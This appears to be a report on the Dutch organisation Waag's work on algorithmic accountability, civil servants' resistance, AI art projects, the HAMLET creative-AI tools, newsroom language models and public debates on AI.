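The algorithm register is a public list in which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It contains more than 1,300 algorithms, according to Waag's page *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*. The page is part of a toolkit for inclusion workers that Waag is making in Algo-Lit, a related European project. Waag suggests that an inclusion worker with a client in Rotterdam search the register for that city's algorithms to find out which system was probably involved in the client's case. It adds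 that visibility only matters if people know how to use the information.

The Algorithm Register describes what an organisation uses in general, so people cannot look up whether a particular algorithm handled their own file. The entry *Calculate childcare allowance*, for example, describes a program that works out how much benefit a parent should get from data such as childcare hours and the hourly rate. A parent who disputes the amount can use this entry, but cannot learn from it why the service chose them for a check, which was the more important question in the benefits affair.

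The register has also been incomplete. According to a motion put to the Tweede Kamer in its 2022–2023 session, the register was not binding, lacked many algorithms and exempted law enforcement. At the end of 2023, Amnesty International (2023) found that every safeguard the government had introduced since the affair was voluntary. Organisations could therefore leave any algorithm they wanted to hide out of the register.

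Waag's earlier project Grip on Own Data set out to analyse the tools the government uses to show citizens what data it processes about them, according to the short description in Waag's *Projects*. Such tools can help someone find a wrong income or address. But in the benefits affair, correct data could also do harm. A parent could have confirmed that her nationality and income were recorded correctly without learning that they raised her risk score.

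The AI Act's right to an explanation goes further because it covers decisions about individuals. Waag notes that the right applies to high-risk systems. These include AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects, so the right may not help someone whom an algorithm only selects for a check.

The Act may not cover simple systems, because it does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. In 2010 an official at the benefits service circulated an example scoring list that gave applicants 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one. Such a list is simple enough to fall outside the Act, yet it discriminates more openly than the later model did. Dutch administrative law requires government bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whatever technology they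 use, but the benefits service often failed to do so.

Both the register and the right to an explanation mainly help people who already suspect that an algorithm was involved. In February 2025 Kathmann, a GroenLinks-PvdA member of the Tweede Kamer, proposed that the government always tell people when automated risk selection has led to a decision about them. Such notices would help Waag's helpdesk more than a longer register would, since an inclusion worker could start from the letter the person had received. Government bodies worried that fraudsters would learn how to avoid selection could tell people that an algorithm had selected them without revealing every indicator.

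### Civil servants who object

Civil servants often know about algorithms that residents never hear of. In the Algo-Resist project, Waag and Tilburg University asked what civil servants can do when they think their organisation is using technology wrongly. The project is part of research by Gijs van Maanen of Tilburg. Aviva de Groot of Leiden University also took part.

Waag held two workshops of about three hours each in Amersfoort, on 11 May and 30 June 2026. Waag's *Wanted* invited municipal officials who work with data, AI or algorithms to take part. Participants discussed how to recognise a problematic policy from the inside and what they could do about it. The organisers said they would not judge participants or tell them how to act.

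Waag reports two preliminary findings. Participants described responses ranging from criticism and advice to changing procedures, contracts or the technology. They often saw criticism as a normal part of their job, but were more likely to regard making changes as resistance. They also said that how freely an official can criticise depends on their role, colleagues and relationships within the organisation.

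This evidence is weak. Waag does not say how many people came, and officials who volunteer for a workshop about resisting technology are probably more critical than their colleagues. The participants discussed situations they had faced or might face, so the findings are about what people say they do. The second finding would also apply to most workplaces.

The history of Dutch benefits gives some support to both. Deloitte warned in 2016 that the benefits service was not retraining its model regularly and that staff did not understand the risk scores, but criticism alone did not stop the service from using the model. The UWV thought a harsh 2013 law on benefit fraud was unjust, but applied it strictly under pressure from the ministry. Several municipalities and the agency that pays state pensions found room in the same law to treat individual cases differently. The inquiry also credits brave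 individuals who stepped in at the right moment.

Waag chose not to prescribe anything, which leaves open when an official should go beyond criticism. An official who objects in writing leaves a record that a court or parliament can examine later. One who quietly changes a selection rule may protect people sooner, but nobody outside the office can check that decision either, and the next official who changes a rule this way may want stricter checks on foreigners.

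## AI projects with artists, newsrooms and students

Waag began working with artists on AI in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Its AI Culture Lab ran a project called AI for Society from then until December 2019, partly funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *AI for Society*, Waag wrote that the power structures behind AI, rather than the technology itself, were a reason for gloom. Stikker argued much the same in 2023, but the lab was more hopeful. Waag thought ominous scenarios dominated the discussion, and it wanted research into safe, humane and democratic uses of AI that put citizens' interests first.

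In its first year, the lab asked what part people can and should play between algorithms and data sets. On a video site, for example, people supply the data but decide very little. An algorithm uses a data set of what they watched to choose what they see next, and their next choices go back into the data.

Waag set up a doctoral-level programme for artists with the Sandberg Institute, an Amsterdam art school. It also held an exhibition called Supre:organism in autumn 2019. The lab belonged to a network of 13 European cultural institutions that the Austrian arts organisation Ars Electronica coordinated until 2021. Ars Electronica's *Waag (Niederlande)* (2018) lists "People's AI" and "Open AI" as the lab's other two lines of research.

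TheirTube, by the designer Tomo Kihara, addresses the lab's question most directly. Kihara presented early research for it at Waag's monthly meetings in 2020, just after AI for Society had formally ended, and showed the finished work at a free online event that December. Visitors to the website choose a persona, such as a conspiracist, a climate denier or a fruitarian, and see what YouTube recommends to such a person. According to STARTS Prize, a European award for art and technology, Kihara based six YouTube accounts on interviews. Each account subscribes to the channels an interviewee followed and watches videos from them, so that it builds up a similar viewing history and gets similar recommendations. The project won a Creative Media Award from the Mozilla Foundation, according to Waag Futurelab's *Lunch meetup* (2020).

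TheirTube lets people see a stranger's YouTube homepage, which they normally can't. It is less useful for explaining how the stranger came to get those recommendations, because the accounts start from channels the interviewees already followed and so cannot show whether YouTube led anyone to those channels. The six accounts also don't measure how common such homepages are. But Kihara published the code, so a researcher could start new accounts with neutral histories and track how the recommendations change.

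### Robots in the greenhouse

In the European Digital Deal, which ran from 2023 to 2025, Waag asked whether AI robots in vegetable greenhouses could improve working conditions. Most people had expected the robots to replace the workers. Nearly 800 artists applied for the project's twelve residencies across Europe, according to Waag Futurelab's *Artists Penelope Cain and Špela Petrič started their Digital Deal residency*. Waag's two artists each received €25,000 and advice from a group of experts.

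Greenhouse cameras take images to optimise production, and Petrič searched these for what the system treats as failure, such as a tired worker, a broken trolley or a disobedient bumblebee. In February 2025 she took five guests, including a philosopher and a choreographer, to Tomatoworld's research greenhouse for a week. They performed choreographies about surveillance, care and worker solidarity while the sensors recorded them. Cain made a nine-minute video in which a small robot remembers caring for a group of plants until the economics changed and the partnership ended badly.

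Both works challenge what counts as valuable in a greenhouse, but neither shows whether a robot could make the job safer or more pleasant. Petrič had planned to work directly with greenhouse workers. Waag Futurelab's *European Digital Deal* thanks the workers at Tomatoworld, but the interviews about the week, held a year later, were with Petrič's guests. Waag still reports less follow-up than this for most of its programmes.

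### HAMLET's seven tools

HAMLET involves Waag more directly in making AI. The European project has twelve partners and runs from January 2025 to December 2027. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists its official objective as to "democratize access" to generative AI in the cultural sector. Stikker had criticised technology companies for failing to keep a similar promise. The HAMLET partners want small organisations to benefit too, and plan an online hub where they can share facilities and pool investments.

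The partners are developing seven experimental tools, which they call "AI Enablers".

| Tool | Developer | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural content generation | Centre for Research and Technology, Hellas (Greece) | Turn a written description into 3D objects and characters |
| Cultural content adaptation | Centre for Research and Technology, Hellas (Greece) | Turn a creative goal into a list of ideas, scored and ranked using audience and trend data |
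| Audience analytics | The Audience Agency (UK) | Find trends in event records, surveys and public data |
| Dance style analysis and generation | CYENS (Cyprus) | Turn video of a dance into a 3D version and analyse its style |
| Immersive design | CYENS (Cyprus) | Let theatre and dance makers edit 3D scenes by speaking |
| Music to movement | Aristotle University of Thessaloniki (Greece) | Extract rhythm, genre and emotion from music to guide movement and visuals |
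| Adaptive narrative | Causa Creations (Austria) | Vary a game's story as people play |

Four pilots test the tools. Causa Creations, a games studio in Vienna, wants an AI game master that can fill in scenes during play. The Munich studio Chimera is exploring whether a small company can use generated objects and still keep its game's style consistent. In the third pilot, the dance companies ICK from Amsterdam and IJAD from London ask whether AI can recognise a choreographer's signature style and suggest movements worth dancing. IJAD also leads the fourth, which uses audience data in performances held both on stage and online.

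Waag interviews people in the sector about their concerns, is developing a design tool for responsible AI, and invites artists to criticise the results. Waag Futurelab's *Open Call for creative interventions* (2026), published in July under the title "Trust me, I'm an AI/rtist", asked for four artists or collectives to test, hack or even break the tools. The selected artists will visit the developers and have access to the technology, data sets, interfaces and the assumptions behind them.

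Waag wants the artists to ask whom the tools are for, which kinds of creativity they help or restrict, and what assumptions about authorship, labour and bodies are built into them, rather than test whether they work. The artists may also look for hidden bias and environmental costs, or invent uses that the developers did not foresee. For example, a choreographer could give the dance tool footage of a dancer in a wheelchair, or of a piece built on stillness, and see what it fails to register. Someone working with the content adaptation tool could enter a deliberately unfashionable idea and trace why it ranks low. Such a ranking deserves suspicion because data on past audiences provide little information about people who never attended.

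The developer Causa Creations shares part of Waag's critique. It refuses to use language models for its storytelling tool because they depend on copyrighted texts or on older texts that often carry the sexism, racism and imperialism of their time. Instead, the tool recombines story elements that the developer's own writers supply, and people or software judge the results.

### Critics inside the project

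The artists probably cannot change the other tools. Their main advantage is access to developers. They can ask why a data set lacks something and perhaps get it added the same week, while an outside critic usually sees only the finished product. They will also present their work in public and to an ethics panel, which makes their objections harder to ignore.

The timetable limits the residencies, which run from January to September 2027, starting when two-thirds of the project is over and ending three months before it closes. If each artist takes one tool, three tools will get no such scrutiny. The fee of €20,000 also has to cover travel, accommodation and production, which leaves a collective little for nine months of work.

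The larger limit in the design of Waag Futurelab's *HAMLET* is that the partners have already promised seven AI tools in its official objective, although the project opens with the question "AI, or not AI?" If an artist concludes that dancers do not need a machine to analyse their style, the partners will still have to deliver one. Artists can therefore influence how a tool works but have very little say in whether it should exist.

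The consortium partners also help choose the artists who will critique their work. Under Waag Futurelab's *HAMLET open call for creative interventions*, at least four jurors assess each proposal, two or three from the consortium and two or three from outside. The artists must produce a performance or installation, but the call does not require developers to respond. A good performance about a flawed tool could therefore end up as publicity for it. Waag could reduce that risk by publishing each objection together with what the developer changed, or why it changed nothing.

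Applications closed on 30 September 2026. By late October Waag Futurelab had not announced a selection on its news page, and there can be no results before the residencies begin.

### Language models for newsrooms

In September 2026 Waag started a two-year project called Digital Autonomy that Fits to help news media depend less on American technology companies. The University of Amsterdam leads it, and the other partners are the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and two Dutch news organisations, De Correspondent and Follow the Money. SIDN, which manages the .nl domain, funds it. Waag Futurelab's *Digital Autonomy that Fits* describes how technology companies train AI on publishers' articles and then compete with those publishers, because people can get the news from an AI product without visiting the source.

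The partners will test existing European and open-source language models, including GPT-NL, which the Dutch research organisations TNO and SURF are developing with texts obtained through agreements with publishers and authors. The partners will also build a tool for readers to search the two organisations' archives. The tool could be a chatbot, a widget or something else, according to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Digital Autonomy that fits*.

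Waag Futurelab's *Veranderend nieuwsgebruik vraagt om technologie die past* (2026) sets three conditions for a good enough alternative. The alternative must work well technically, suit the way journalists work, and fit values such as reliability and independence, so a European origin is not enough. Editors and readers will help decide what these conditions mean in practice, and Waag will use their answers in the tests. Waag has not yet said how much worse an alternative may be than a big company's model.

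Whether a language model is good enough probably depends on the task. Suppose a reader asks what Follow the Money has written about a certain company. The model has little to do in a tool that returns five articles with the relevant passages, so it could be good enough for that but unacceptable in a chatbot that writes its own summary. The chatbot could accuse the wrong company of fraud, and for an investigative newsroom one such mistake might mean a lawsuit.

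Waag also asks which new dependencies may follow. It doesn't list any, but some are easy to foresee. A newsroom that runs an open-source model itself needs suitable computers and people who can maintain it. If it rents the computers from an American cloud company, it depends on that company instead. If the developers stop work on the model, the newsroom can keep the old version, but readers will compare it with newer products. European models are also not always open-source, and a European company can withdraw a closed model just as an American one can.

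Waag Futurelab will help to assess GPT-NL, but it is also helping to shape the model. In another project with TNO, it is testing a way to identify values with civil society organisations and embed them in GPT-NL. The newsrooms have less reason than Waag to be lenient, because their own readers will use the result.

The project runs until August 2028, so it has no findings yet. By then newer models will probably have replaced most of those being tested. The planned framework for comparing dependencies should stay useful longer than the models' scores. Waag has meanwhile launched another alternative of its own, the social media platform oso.social.

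### Lectures and the Paradiso debate

Waag brings its critique to a wider public in a yearly lecture, the State of the Internet. Stikker gave the 2025 lecture in Amsterdam on 15 May, for Waag's thirtieth anniversary. Tickets cost €16, according to the University of Groningen's *The State of the Internet 2025* (2025). In *The State of the Internet 2025 with Marleen Stikker* (2025), Waag Futurelab invited people short of money to get in touch.

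Stikker made five proposals, which Waag Futurelab's *Alternatives to big tech* lists:

- a public "EuroStack" of European technology
- mandatory randomised controlled trials for all AI
- an AI taskforce for media and culture
- control of social media by society as a whole
- a fund for independent technology and design

The second goes further than her earlier comparison with medicines. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a product or go without it, then compare the outcomes. This could work well for an AI tutor, but "all AI" also includes spam filters and spelling checkers, for which a compulsory trial would cost more than it was worth.

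On 10 April 2026, Fieke Jansen, co-founder of the Critical Infrastructure Lab at the University of Amsterdam, spoke about the physical side of AI. In the event announcement, EDRi's *The State of the Internet 2026 with Fieke Jansen* (2026), the organisers linked large data centres to pressure on the power grid, rising energy bills and less reliable water supplies for people living nearby. One panel included Swaan Dekkers, who leads AI innovation for the City of Amsterdam, so the audience also heard from a government that uses AI.

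The Paradiso debate on 6 September 2026 had more political weight. The arts association Kunsten '92 organises this yearly meeting on culture and politics, and Waag joined the editorial team for the 2026 edition, which was about generative AI. In *Opening Paradisodebat 6 september 2026*, Bartelse (2026) told a packed hall that the cultural sector should help build public AI and open models, because AI companies had built so much on the sector's work. The keynote speaker, software developer Bert Hubert, noted afterwards that artists and performers had sat alongside politicians and the heads of ministries.

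In *Kunsten '92 praatje*, Hubert (2026) described himself as a programmer in mourning, whose whole profession had switched to AI in about eighteen months. He told the audience not to dismiss the technology, but also not to assume that something is good because it is impressive. *Terugblik Paradisodebat 2026* (Dijksterhuis, 2026) reports that Hubert complained about Europe putting €30 billion into AI factories, which he compared to paying for paper mills and printing presses to encourage literature. He preferred a German programme that supports ten teams for two years with €125 million and then gives the best three €1 billion each.

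The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. The composer Johan van der Voet called AI the greatest gold robbery of the century. Payal Arora, professor of inclusive AI cultures at Utrecht University, replied that copyright was a "romantic illusion" that had never worked for most creative people. She argued that AI could democratise creativity and that Europe should learn from the more optimistic global South. When someone raised the low pay of the people who train AI, she said their work must become visible but did not say who should enforce better conditions. The programme was better for including her, since she challenged a premise of Waag's own argument.

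The politicians largely agreed that Europe needs independence from Big Tech. Like Stikker, Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt wanted AI tested before release, as medicines are. But the politicians showed little enthusiasm for the Raad voor Cultuur's proposed taskforce on generative AI, which resembles Stikker's third proposal. Dijksterhuis found it striking how little they had said about culture. Asked about their plans for 2027, most promised fair pay, copyright protection or action against piracy, and only Volt asked for more money.

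None of them took up Arora's advice, according to Nan van Houte, an adviser to the Raad voor Cultuur, in Cultureel Persbureau's *Following the #Paradiso debate* (2026). Van Houte left thinking that artists may need protection other than exclusive rights to their work. Beyond this one reaction, there is little evidence of what audiences took away from these events. Waag shares recordings of its lectures but does not seem to have published any survey of attendees.

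### Courses

Five days after Paradiso, Hubert taught Waag Futurelab's one-day *Masterclass digital power and sovereignty* with Stikker and Reijer Passchier, the legal scholar who had appeared with her at the senate hearing. Waag promised practical steps for regaining control over data, processes and choices. Hubert had also been on the panel at Stikker's 2025 lecture. People who follow Waag's programme therefore hear a small group of speakers who share many of its views.

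Waag Futurelab's *Masterclass Net Politics* (2025) was a nine-session course for current and future decision-makers, planned for that autumn. Waag cancelled it without giving a reason. The speakers were to come from organisations such as Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The fee was €1,950 before tax, or €195 at the scholarship rate. Waag's three workshops on data management for Amsterdam civil society organisations are free.

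Waag Futurelab offers schools two-day training camps in 2026–2027 on using technology creatively in the classroom. In its RenAIssance project, it is investigating which AI skills higher and vocational education should teach arts students for work in the cultural sector.
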